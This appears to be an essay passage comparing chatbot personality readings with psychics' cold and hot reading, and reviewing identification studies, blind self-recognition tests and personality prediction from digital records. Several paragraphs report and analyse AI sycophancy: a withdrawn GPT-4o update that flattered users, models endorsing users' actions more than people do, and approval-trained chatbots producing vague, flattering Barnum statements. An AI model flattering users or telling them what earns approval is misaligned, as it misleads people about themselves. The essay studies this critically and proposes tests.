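In hot reading, the performer already has facts about the client and hides this. Some readers look clients up in directories or have an assistant search the coats that clients leave outside. In 1986 the magician James Randi and his associates exposed the faith healer Peter Popoff, whose wife was radioing him details from the audience's prayer cards.

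Sceptics caught another performer in 2017 by planting false information. They prepared fake Facebook profiles for two people, who then attended a show by the medium Thomas John without knowing what the profiles contained. He gave them supposed messages from dead relatives that included details from the profiles. Since the two couldn't have given those details away by their reactions, he or his staff must have read the profiles.

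A chatbot that stores notes about past chats can produce the same effect without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the teacher mentioned in March that she hates letting people down, and in October the chatbot tells her that she fears disappointing others. If she has forgotten the earlier message, the chatbot's restatement of it will look like insight. Unlike the psychic's client, who doesn't know that the psychic has the information, the chatbot's user supplied it and can usually look up what the chatbot has saved.

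Besides saved notes, a chatbot may have the user's account name, rough location and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user has written for it. One participant in the discussion of *Claude knows who you are* reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could identify them from their custom instructions alone.

Careful testers therefore remove these sources first. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat before asking Claude to identify him from his writing. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Claude named the journalist Kelsey Piper each time, even when a friend repeated her test on another computer and when she ran it through the API, the interface that programmers use, with no identifying context.

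The sceptics' trick with the fake profiles would work here too. A user could save a false note that she grew up on a farm and see whether a rural childhood turns up in the chatbot's supposed insights about her.

### The chatbot as an accidental psychic

Hyman called an early chatbot "a primitive cold reader" almost half a century before ChatGPT. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written the program, called Doctor, which imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in a patient's sentences and turning the sentences into questions. When a woman wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, Doctor replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" If it found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Some patients became emotionally involved with it even when they knew how simple it was.

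Since 2023, critics of language models have made a similar argument about modern chatbots. They point out that the most frequent users are often enthusiasts, like a psychic's audience, and that publicity leads them to expect the chatbot to be intelligent. Warnings that the technology makes mistakes give users an excuse for each miss, like a medium's explanation that the spirits are hard to hear. The user then offers personal details, and the chatbot replies with fluent, confident sentences that she connects to her own life.

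The strongest part of this argument concerns training. To turn a raw language model into a chatbot, developers have people rank alternative replies, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with the second model. Raters usually can't check whether a reply about a stranger is accurate, so they must judge it by how perceptive it sounds. Barnum statements sound perceptive and are hard to contradict. Developers could therefore train a chatbot to cold-read without anyone knowing how cold reading works, just as some psychics learn the technique from their clients' approval and sincerely believe in their powers.

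Research on sycophancy supports the idea that approval can push a chatbot in this direction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more.

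But a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel isn't necessarily writing Barnum statements about her. For a more direct test, researchers could give the same people's messages to a model before and after training it on human approval, and count how many statements in each set of profiles almost anyone would accept as true of themselves.

Generic text that the user makes fit can't explain how Claude named Piper. Some critics argue that a chatbot's replies only look specific and are really text of this kind, which was a reasonable suspicion in 2023.

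### Truesight

The opposite view is that a model can infer facts about a writer that the text doesn't state, an ability that people who study language models informally call "truesight." *Truesight* gives the example of a model that reads a paragraph and concludes that the author is probably from Northern Europe, works in finance and was typing on a phone.

The way language models are trained gives good reason to expect some ability of this kind. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the next word depends heavily on who is writing. An economist and a schoolchild would continue the same sentence differently. A model that picks up signs of the writer's age, education or native language will therefore predict the next word better, so it can learn to recognise those signs without being explicitly trained to. The signs may be very small. In the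 discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, one participant reported that Claude took "quite exciting" and "towards" as hints of British English.

*Truesight* acknowledges that most of the evidence so far is anecdotal. It also lists more ordinary explanations for a correct guess, such as a text that gives the answer away, a revealing company or place name, or an author whose work was in the model's training data. The post proposes tests that would remove names, paraphrase the text and separate private authors from published ones, but it reports no results.

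An experiment in 2024 did measure one part of truesight. Researchers on a training programme in AI safety took essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had written in 2012 and gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, about 300 words from each person. They asked it for the author's sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, education (college or not) and age (over 30 or not). They also recorded how much probability the model gave to each possible answer, and scored those probabilities with the Brier score:

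$$B = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives answer $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With two possible answers, a model that gives 90% to the correct one scores 0.02, an even split scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The researchers compared the model with a baseline that set each answer's probability to its share of the population, so the model couldn't do well just by knowing which groups are large.

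GPT-3.5 got the author's sex right 86% of the time. It also clearly beat the baseline on education and ethnicity, but not on age or sexual orientation. Age may have been an unfair test, since people on dating sites have a reason to understate it. To the researchers' surprise, a newer GPT-4 model was not clearly better.

People describe themselves in dating profiles, so the model didn't always need subtle cues. One of the published examples mentions looking good in a suit, and another states the writer's politics outright. As a partial check, the researchers also tested the model on student essays about set topics, published too recently to be in its training data. It still got the writer's sex right about 80% of the time, which is good evidence that it could infer something from ordinary prose.

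Correctly guessing demographic facts is weaker evidence that a model can describe a personality. Mulholland's reader could see his client's sex and approximate age before she sat down, and he used those facts only as a starting point for his guesses. The researchers said they cared more about beliefs and personality, but chose demographic facts because those were what the available data recorded.

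Newer models have done far more impressive things with a single text, but the main measurements concern identity. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* *author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, produced these results:

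| Texts | Author correctly named |
|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% |
| Published peer reviews from Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Scientific preprints (any co-author counted) | 46% |
| Comments by very active Reddit users (username) | 69% |

The conference reviews had never been public, and the other texts appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Vague wording can't explain the results either, because a name is either right or wrong. The model's stated confidence was also informative, and when it was 25% or higher, the model was right 87% of the time.

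These successes depend on the model having seen the author's other writing. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated very familiar, 20% of those by moderately familiar writers and none of 91 by unknown writers. The teacher with the broken boiler has probably published very little, so a model is unlikely to recognise her. These tests don't show what it could infer about her without knowing who she is.

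A model can also recognize a well-known essayist from three paragraphs and add what it learned in training about her career, family and opinions. The resulting profile might be detailed and correct, and might seem to come entirely from her prose style, but most of it would be a hot reading. Tests of whether a model can infer traits from text should therefore use people the model doesn't know.

### Why stories can't settle it

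Many reports of truesight come from individuals. *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a collection of links that the essayist Gwern has kept updating, includes several from 2026 by people whom Claude had recognised. Few people would post about a chatbot failing to identify them, but some failures do get reported. One participant in the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that a model did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on a small set of texts, most of them the participant's own. Another writer, whom three models had identified from recent paragraphs, tried two of those models on four college application drafts from 2003, and neither recognised him.

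Selective sharing can make luck look like skill. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for a profile, and each profile contains one specific guess that is right by chance for one reader in a thousand. About a thousand people will then have an astonishing story to post, and the rest will have nothing. The magician William Larsen, who devised the blindfold act, understood this and reassured other performers that if they failed completely with one person in a room of 50, they would still amaze the other 49.

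Selection also happens within a single profile. One user had GPT-4, before it was trained as a chatbot, continue a personal blog post. The model invented a second post listing ideas the author endorsed. The user was startled to find several unusual beliefs that they held but thought they hadn't revealed. According to a footnote, the list also included beliefs the user did not hold, and others they had never considered but would agree with on reflection. The model also missed the user's main interest at the time. Without a count of all the statements, nobody can tell how surprising the hits were.

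Piper's report deserves more weight than most. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude needed 150 words of text. Piper had a specific answer in mind before she asked, she ruled out the obvious hidden sources, and earlier models had failed, generally with what she called "flattering wrong answers". A lucky guess is very unlikely under those conditions, so even one success shows that the ability exists. The study by Desai and colleagues adds evidence of how often the model would succeed with other people, which a single case can't show. A story about an uncanny personality reading has none of these advantages, because the person being described decides what counts as a hit after seeing the reading.

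Users can easily overlook their own part in making a profile seem accurate. The medium Tyler Henry once asked the television presenter Ross Mathews why he (Henry) was "connecting to Bambi". Mathews explained that his father, a hunter, wouldn't shoot deer because of the film. In an interview afterwards, Mathews thought it was weird that Henry had known this, although Mathews had told him.

### From a vague guess to an insight in four turns

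The same thing could happen to the teacher within a few minutes. Suppose she asks a chatbot what it has noticed about her, and it replies that something in her past still affects how she deals with authority. She wonders whether this refers to her first head teacher, who used to pick apart her lesson plans in staff meetings.

In its second message, the chatbot tells her that this criticism taught her to over-prepare her lessons. She answers that it didn't really, because she mostly improvises at school, but that she did rewrite an email to her landlord four times. The chatbot's third message is "That makes sense. You feel safe in the classroom, so the habit comes out with people who have power over you." She is impressed, and mentions that she has been putting off a call to her bank.

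The fourth message reads, "You rehearse and delay with powerful people because a head teacher once humiliated you in front of your colleagues." That evening she tells a friend that the chatbot worked out what her head teacher had done to her.

The opening guess would fit almost anyone who has had a parent, a teacher or a boss. She supplied the details about the head teacher, the staff meetings, the email and the bank. The guess about her lessons was wrong, but the third message presented it as support for the theory, much as Betty did with the brick houses. The chatbot's main addition to the final sentence is a causal claim, which nobody has checked.

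A researcher could test what the chatbot can infer without her help by opening a new session with no stored memory, giving it a fixed set of her old messages and having it write the whole profile at once. She would not see the profile or answer any questions until the researcher had saved it. If her old messages never mention the head teacher, the story about the staff meetings should no longer appear. The profile might still say that she softens her complaints, because the chatbot could infer that from the emails to her landlord.

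The researcher could also restart the original conversation and answer with a different person's replies. If the chatbot then explained, just as confidently, that she avoids conflict because of a strict father, its insight would have come from the replies, since her old messages were the same both times.

A model can legitimately use feedback from the person it is profiling. Good interviewers learn about people by asking questions, and a model that does the same may produce a better profile. The researcher then has to treat the answers as part of the evidence and credit the model only for what it gets right beyond them.

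Without her replies, the chatbot could still tell her that she is hard on herself. To control for statements like that, the researcher would have to mix her profile with decoys and see whether she can pick out her own, as in controlled tests of mediums and astrologers.

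## Blind tests in which people pick out their own profile

Suppose a researcher gives a teacher five descriptions and asks her to pick out her own. A chatbot wrote one from her messages and the other four, the decoys, from other people's messages. The research assistant who hands her the pages doesn't know which is hers, and so can't give it away with a smile or a pause. If the chatbot's profiles contain no information about individuals, she has a one in five chance of picking her own, however perceptive the descriptions sound.

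Barnum statements don't help the chatbot in this test, because the decoys contain them too. The test also has a baseline that ratings lack, because we can calculate how many people would pick the right profile by guessing.

### How many correct picks are enough

Call each correct pick a hit. If *n* targets each see *m* profiles and all of them guess, the probability of getting at least *k* hits is

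$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{n} \binom{n}{x}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{x}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-x}$$

Sixty targets with five profiles each would average 12 hits by guessing. They would get 17 or more hits about 7.7% of the time and 18 or more about 4.3% of the time. A researcher who uses the customary 5% level, and who only cares about results better than chance, therefore needs 18. The threshold depends on how many profiles each person sees:

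| Profiles per target | Average hits from 60 guessers | Hits that pass the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 37 (62%) |
| 3 | 20 | 27 (45%) |
| 5 | 12 | 18 (30%) |
| 10 | 6 | 11 (18%) |

Longer line-ups make a lucky result less likely, but few people will read ten profiles of themselves and strangers with equal care.

The researcher also needs enough targets to detect a real effect. Suppose people would pick their own profile out of five 35% of the time in the long run. By the usual approximation, about 50 targets give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result. The approximation is slightly optimistic because the number of hits must be a whole number. With 50 targets, significance requires 16 hits and the power is only 72%. With 60 targets, the power is 83%.

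A hit rate of 35% would be good evidence that the profiles contain some information, but it wouldn't mean that 35% of people recognised themselves. If a share *r* of the targets recognise their profile and the rest guess, the hit rate *h* is $r + (1-r)/m$, so

$$r = \frac{h - 1/m}{1 - 1/m} = \frac{0.35 - 0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.19$$

On this simple model, fewer than one in five targets recognised their profile. But people's hunches vary in strength, which is a reason to have them rank all five profiles instead of choosing one. Targets who were guessing would give their own profile an average rank of 3, and an average of about 2.7 or lower from 60 targets would be significant at the 5% level. Before looking at the data, the researcher should decide whether to count first places or average the ranks.

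### Real, fake and inverted test reports

Psychologists ran such tests long before language models existed. In 1955 Sundberg gave students two interpretations of their answers to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. One was genuine and the other was fake, and the students could not reliably tell which was real. According to Dickson and Kelly, women tended to prefer the fake, though men did not.

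Sundberg's results also suggest why people may not pick their own report. Two judges later found five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones in the interpretations that students accepted most, but only twice as many in those they accepted least. Students also tended to accept shorter interpretations. A reader may therefore choose a short, kind report over a long, blunt and accurate one, even if she knows herself well.

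Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) made decoys by inverting students' scores on the California Psychological Inventory, so that a dominant student's decoy described someone submissive. To reject such a decoy, a student has to know which end of a scale describes them. Final-year and graduate students reliably chose their real profile, but second-year students did not.

The 17 younger students were too few to show that they didn't know themselves. Each chose between two profiles, so 13 had to choose correctly for the result to pass the 5% level. If their true hit rate had been 65%, a group that small would have reached 13 only about a quarter of the time. Greene and colleagues then ran a second experiment with second-year students, who did pick out their real CPI profiles and were even better at recognising their real scores on an aptitude test. The researchers suspected that small samples also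 explained why earlier experiments had found no recognition among such students.

Most students probably score on the desirable side of most scales, so a decoy made by inverting their scores describes an unpleasant person. Some students may therefore have picked the right profile only because it was the nicer one.

### Carlson's test of astrologers

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), published in *Nature* in 1985, describes the best-known recognition test. Astrologers wrote personality readings from volunteers' natal charts, which show the positions of the planets at birth. Each volunteer received three readings, their own and two that Carlson drew at random from the other volunteers'. The astrologers who advised him predicted that at least half of the volunteers would pick their own, compared with the third expected from guessing.

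To remove giveaways, Carlson excluded anyone who had ever had a chart drawn up and anyone who strongly disbelieved in astrology. The astrologers typed their readings under fixed headings and left out ages, advice and astrological terms. Volunteers might still choose a reading because it matched what they had heard about their star sign. So each volunteer had a partner with the same sign, at least three years older or younger, who judged the same three readings, none of which was the partner's own. If the partners chose the volunteers' readings as often as the volunteers did, something other than astrology was influencing their choices.

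Of the 83 volunteers, 28 picked their own reading, almost exactly the 27.7 expected from guessing. The partners chose the volunteers' readings more often, 42 times out of 94, compared with an expected 31 or so. Carlson attributed this to chance. The readings can't simply have been more appealing than their decoys, because the volunteers would then have favoured them too.

Carlson knew that this result would mean little if people can't recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, so he checked. Volunteers also tried to find their own CPI profile among three, and 25 of 56 succeeded, against 18.7 expected from guessing. He concluded that they could not do it, and therefore refused to count their failure with the readings against astrology. (He based his case against astrology on a separate test, in which astrologers tried to match charts to CPI profiles.)

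The data are compatible with a modest ability to pick out one's own profile and with none, so "could not do it" is too strong. The volunteers got 25 hits, one short of the customary 5% threshold, and guessers would do at least that well about 5.1% of the time. Carlson set a stricter standard of 2.5 standard deviations above chance, which required 28 hits. Even if people could find their own profile half the time, 56 volunteers would fall short of that in about 45% of such experiments. But the partners chose the same profiles nearly as often, 21 times out of 50, so there isn't much sign of recognition.

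The volunteers also had a hard task, because a CPI profile is a graph of 18 scores, which they had to interpret with the help of a summary sheet. Carlson listed this difficulty among the possible reasons they failed, along with reluctance to admit to unwelcome traits, a questionnaire that measures the wrong things, and poor self-knowledge. At his request, the questionnaire's author, Harrison Gough, searched for any experiment showing that people could recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. He found none, although Greene, Harris and Macon had published one four years earlier, using the same questionnaire.

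Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, criticised the design and the analysis. Carlson drew the decoys at random, so some line-ups contained three very similar profiles, as one of the astrologers had complained. Ertel would have preferred pairs, which are easier to judge. He also objected that Carlson analysed first, second and third choices separately. When he combined first and second choices in the astrologers' matching test, he counted 86 hits out of 116, where guessing would give 77.3 (*p* = 0.054).

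Ertel's complaint is fair, because Carlson had planned to look at first and second choices together. But the astrologers' prediction still failed. They had expected to make the right first choice for at least 58 of the 116 charts and did so for only 40. Most of the surplus Ertel found comes from their second choices, and Ertel himself doesn't think the results are enough to establish astrology.

Carlson also threw away some of his own data because volunteers who liked a reading overall ranked nearly all of its sections first, even though he had asked them to judge each section separately. The same problem applies to any profile with several parts. Five sections judged by one person are then closer to one observation than to five, and a researcher who counted them as five would find significant results far too easily.

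### Questionnaires, horoscopes and mediums

In *Science versus the Stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 college students two astrological summaries, one real and one bogus, and two summaries of Big Five scores from a short questionnaire, also one real and one bogus. The students picked out their real Big Five summary more often than chance, but not their real astrological one. They rated both kinds of summary as accurate, so their ratings alone would have made astrology seem valid.

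In a critique also titled *Science versus the Stars*, the astrologer Robert Currey objects that the comparison was unfair because the questionnaire summaries covered only five dimensions, which made them easier to judge than the astrological summaries, with their 29 statements. Currey also points out that among students who rated one astrological summary above the other, about 55% preferred the real one. That is no evidence for astrology, because even if all 52 students had expressed a preference, 33 of them (63%) would have to have preferred the real summary for the result to pass the 5% significance level.

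His other objection matters more for language models. The questionnaire summaries repeated the students' own answers, which made them easy to recognise. A chatbot profile can pass the test in the same way if the user often describes her own personality in her messages.

In tests of mediums, a sitter who knows that a reading is hers will look for ways to make it fit, so the judging needs to be blind. *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* (Wiseman and O'Keeffe, 2001) examined two studies that newspapers had reported as scientific proof of life after death. It found that the judging was not blind, the control group was inappropriate, and the precautions against the medium picking up cues through ordinary sight or hearing were too weak.

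In *Testing alleged mediumship*, O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005) devised a method to prevent these problems and used it to test several professional mediums. They found no evidence of mediumistic ability. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, sitters rated some statements highly regardless of whom the medium had meant them for. These statements tended to be general, such as a remark about a male relative. Some sound specific even though most people would agree with them, such as a statement that the sitter has a scar on their left knee. O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggest also using their method to test ordinary claims in clinical, occupational and forensic work. It could also be used to test a chatbot's claim to know its user.

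### Choosing the decoys

Poorly chosen decoys can produce a high hit rate even when the profiles contain almost no information about the targets. Suppose the profiles reveal each target's sex but nothing about their personality. If the researcher draws four decoys at random from a group with equal numbers of men and women, a typical target can rule out two of them by sex alone. Averaged over all possible line-ups, targets would find their own profile about 39% of the time. That is 23 hits out of 60, far above the threshold of 18.

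Age, job and hobbies can also give away whose profile it is. Removing the lesson plans and the half-marathon from the teacher's profile may not be enough, because "patient with small children" still points to her. The researcher can use decoy profiles of other women her age who teach in primary schools, then check for remaining giveaways by telling a stranger only her age, sex and occupation and asking them to pick her profile. If strangers given these details about the targets pick the right profiles more often than chance, the targets' own correct picks are weak evidence that the profiles are accurate.

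Decoys should resemble the target in the facts that anyone could use to identify her, but the researcher should let their personalities vary. This is consistent with Ertel's complaint that Carlson's decoys were too similar. If all five teachers are equally anxious, she can't use anxiety to pick out her own profile, and the test will underestimate how accurate the model's profile is.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) tested personalised chatbots by replacing records in a user's profile with another user's records on similar content, with records from a random user, or with another user's entire profile, and measuring how the model's output changed. A recognition test could use the same steps. If people can tell their profile from a random stranger's but not from that of someone who asks about similar things, the model has mostly learned what they talk about. The paper also checked whether its matching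 procedure could create a difference by itself, and a recognition test would benefit from the same check.

The profiles also need to match in length and tone. A researcher can have the same model write every profile to the same length, but the model may still flatter some people more than others. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), language models consistently scored people higher on socially desirable traits than those people scored themselves. If the teacher's profile is the most flattering of the five, she may choose it for that reason alone. A good way to detect this is to use partners, as Carlson did. Another teacher of the same age and sex judges the same five profiles, none of which is hers. If such partners choose the target's profile as often as the target does, that profile is probably just more attractive than the others.

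### When people can't find themselves

A recognition test measures how well a profile agrees with a person's view of themselves, so an accurate profile can fail it. The teacher, for example, may not realise how much she softens her complaints. She would then reject a profile that correctly described this in favour of a decoy that called her direct, and the model's score would fall.

If people fail to pick out the profile a model wrote of them, a researcher can narrow down the reasons by also asking them to pick out their own questionnaire profile, as Carlson did. If they recognise the questionnaire profile but not the model's, they evidently know enough about themselves, and can express it well enough, to pass a test of this kind. But they may be wrong about a trait both when they answer the questionnaire and when they choose a profile, in which case the comparison wouldn't settle whether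 the model is right about that trait.

Another solution is to have acquaintances judge the profile. A friend has seen how the teacher behaves with waiters, colleagues and her sister, and has less reason to protect her self-image. There is some direct evidence that acquaintances notice what strangers miss. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested language models that imitated one person's replies, using personal data collected over time. Five strangers did not favour the real replies and significantly preferred one model's, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. This suggests that a profile that fools a stranger may not fool a friend, but the groups were very small and the judges may have recognised turns of phrase instead of traits.

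Asking acquaintances to pick out the teacher's profile raises other problems. They know about the half-marathon, so the researcher has to remove identifying facts that they would recognize, as well as those she would. A colleague may never have seen her deal with a landlord, and so may be unable to judge that part of the profile. The teacher also has to agree to let her friends read a description drawn from her private chats.

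When several judges try to pick out the same person's profile, their agreement is also worth checking, because judges who are usually right must often agree. The website Clearer Thinking asked astrologers to pick a person's natal chart out of five, and overall they did no better than guessing. Those who reported the most expertise agreed with each other on 28% of choices, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. If a teacher's friends agree that rarely about which profile is hers, most of them must be wrong.

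### Profiles written by language models

Very few researchers have tested whether people can recognize their own profiles when a language model wrote them. None appears to have asked people to pick out their own personality profile, written by a current model from their posts or chats, from among profiles of comparable strangers.

The closest example is a small experiment in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024). At a school in Connecticut, 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 read four pairs of science paragraphs and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The paragraphs differed in style, for example in whether they used imagery. GPT-4 turned each pupil's four choices into a short profile of how that pupil liked to learn, then wrote a second profile that described the opposite preferences. At the end of the session, the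 pupils saw both profiles in random order, without labels, and picked the one that described them better.

Fourteen of the 23 participants picked their own profile. Guessing would give 11 or 12 correct picks, and 16 would have passed the 5% level in a one-sided test, so the result is compatible with guessing (two-sided *p* = 0.405). Because the sample is so small, it is also compatible with fairly good recognition. The profiles were based on only four choices between paragraphs, which can't reveal much about anyone.

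The order of events may also have affected the result. Before choosing a profile, the pupils had compared generic science texts with texts that GPT-4 had rewritten to fit a profile. Of the 12 pupils whose texts were rewritten to fit their true profile, nine later picked that profile. Of the 11 whose texts were rewritten to fit the opposite profile, only five picked the true one. The rewritten texts could have influenced the pupils' choice, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, so the recognition test should have come first.

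The same session gave weak evidence that the profiles contained useful information anyway. Pupils chose the rewritten text over the generic one 15 times out of 24 when it followed their true profile, but 8 times out of 22 when it followed the opposite profile (one-sided *p* = 0.059). If that difference is real, the profiles could predict what pupils would prefer even though the pupils didn't clearly recognise them.

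A larger experiment used decoys but asked for ratings instead of a choice. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, had three language models describe the musical taste of 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer. Each employee rated 17 descriptions from 1 to 7 without knowing whose they were. Twelve came from their own listening history and five from other people's. The researchers scored each real profile by subtracting the median rating that the same person gave to the decoys:

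$$\delta_{u,i} = r_{u,i} - \operatorname{median}(\text{ratings by } u \text{ of the decoys})$$

Subtracting the decoy ratings corrects for people who rate everything highly. Employees rated their own profiles higher than the decoys, so the descriptions did contain information about them. But people know what they listen to, and could recognize a profile that did little more than summarize their 15 most-played tracks. The researchers reduced this problem by telling the models not to rely too heavily on the names of artists and tracks. Employees might also have noticed that 12 of the 17 descriptions resembled one another, which could have helped them pick out their own. The writing also affected the ratings. Llama's profiles, which were the longest on average, scored highest, while profiles covering one month of listening scored about the same as those covering a whole year.

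Other recent studies have used similar tests, but did not ask people to pick out their own profile blind. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month and then judged, blind, answers that a model had written on their behalf from different kinds of evidence. A model can, however, imitate someone's answers without describing the person correctly. Participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* also compared answers, and generally preferred those written from their inferred profile to generic ones. But they had already read that profile and the evidence for it, which had led them to revise their ratings of themselves.

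*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) used language models as judges. One model wrote life stories from the questionnaire scores of 290 people, and other models tried to match stories with scores, choosing among five options each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were each right about 79% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95%, but it had also helped to prepare the stories. The researchers searched 2.3 million words of text and found no sentence that closely copied a questionnaire item, so the judges weren't simply spotting repeated wording. The results show that a story can preserve the scores it was based on. The test didn't require the writing model to infer those scores from anything the 290 people had said or done, or require those people to recognise themselves.

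## Personality predicted from likes, posts and phone data

A researcher can also test a model without showing anyone a profile. From about 2013, psychologists and computer scientists collected records of what thousands of people did on Facebook or on their phones, and had the same people fill in a personality questionnaire. They checked whether a statistical model could predict the questionnaire scores from the records. These studies were the first large body of evidence that online behaviour carries information about personality. They used models far simpler than a language model, but researchers have since given Facebook posts to language models too.

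### Testing a model on people it has not seen

Suppose a researcher has the Facebook Likes and questionnaire scores of 1,000 people. She fits a model to 900 of them by having a computer search for the combination of Likes that best reproduces their scores. Then she gives the model only the Likes of the other 100 people and correlates its predictions with their actual scores. In tenfold cross-validation, she does this ten times, holding out a different 100 people each time, so that each person's score is predicted by a model fitted without their data.

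A high correlation between predicted and measured personality scores means very little unless the model is tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) used 1,821 measures of phone use from 624 people. With more measures than people, even a simple linear model can usually reproduce every score exactly, and could do so if the scores were random numbers, so its errors would appear only when it was tested on new people.

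Held-out testing also rules out subjective validation, because nobody reads a description and searches their memory for an episode that makes it fit. Barnum statements don't raise the correlation either, because they fit almost everyone and a correlation depends on differences between people.

The test does not rule out other explanations. A model can still gain some accuracy from echoes in people's posts, or just by working out their age and sex.

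### Likes and posts

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let people take psychological tests. The sample was 58,466 American volunteers with an average of 170 Likes each. About 54,000 of them had taken a 20-item Big Five questionnaire.

The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever the person had clicked Like. Singular-value decomposition reduced each row to 100 numbers that summarise the kinds of things that person Likes. A linear regression then predicted the trait scores from those numbers, with tenfold cross-validation. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits.

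Most of the clues were weak and indirect. People who Liked Hello Kitty, for example, tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness. One Like made the model slightly more accurate than guessing, and each further Like helped slightly less than the last. The researchers also predicted attributes other than personality, and for these they could check whether the model was only repeating what users had openly stated. Fewer than 5% of the users they classed as gay had Liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely mostly on less direct Likes, such as Britney Spears.

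Posts overlap more obviously with the questionnaires used to measure personality. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers without deciding in advance which words to look for. Neurotic people used the phrase "sick of" and the word "depressed" unusually often, and writing that you are depressed is close to answering part of the questionnaire. The predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 when the researchers used only ready-made word lists.

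Several of the same researchers then tested a similar model in more ways. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) fitted a model to the status updates of 66,732 people and tested it on another 4,824. Everyone had written at least 1,000 words. The model counted words, short phrases, emoticons and topics (clusters of words with related meanings). Its predictions correlated with self-reports at about 0.38 on average.

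Park and colleagues also compared the predictions with ratings by friends, which were available for 745 people. The predictions agreed with the friends' ratings and contained information about the self-reports that those ratings lacked. The predictions were also fairly stable over six months. Friends' ratings are a useful second criterion, but status updates go to a user's whole network, so the friends may have based their ratings partly on the same posts.

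### Calls, apps and battery charge

Stachl and colleagues largely avoided echoes because their app recorded no names or message contents. For 30 days it logged about 25 million events on volunteers' Android phones, including calls, app use, music, location and battery charge. The volunteers, who were mostly well educated and just under 24 on average, also answered a 300-item questionnaire.

The better of the two kinds of model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Choosing the model's settings by how well they did on the test people would have made the test unfair, so Stachl and colleagues chose them by a second round of cross-validation inside each training group.

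The median correlations in the paper's abstract, 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for their narrower facets, are the results for the best-predicted trait, extraversion, and the best-predicted facet, sociableness. They are medians over repeated splits of the same people, not over traits or facets. The correlation was 0.31 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for openness and only 0.05 for agreeableness. The model predicted emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, no better than a baseline that gave everyone the average score.

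This pattern makes sense. Calls, especially at night, were the best clues to extraversion, and phones record them directly. People who love order were more likely to unplug their phones when the battery was above 60%. It is harder to see how a call log would show whether the teacher is "patient and nurturing".

### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) is a meta-analysis of social media studies, and *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* lists its result for each trait. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combines 21 phone studies, including the one by Stachl and colleagues.

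| Trait | Social media, pooled | Smartphones, pooled | Stachl and colleagues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.24 | No better than baseline |

The pooled phone figures for agreeableness and neuroticism are probably too high. Only four of the 21 studies supplied correlations for a model's predictions. For the other 17, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest correlation between the trait and any single measure of phone use, ignoring its sign. They meant this to approximate what a model using all the measures would achieve, but it gives a positive number even when none of the measures is related to the trait. If a study had 100 people and 50 measures unrelated to each other or to agreeableness, the strongest correlation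 would typically be about 0.25 by chance.

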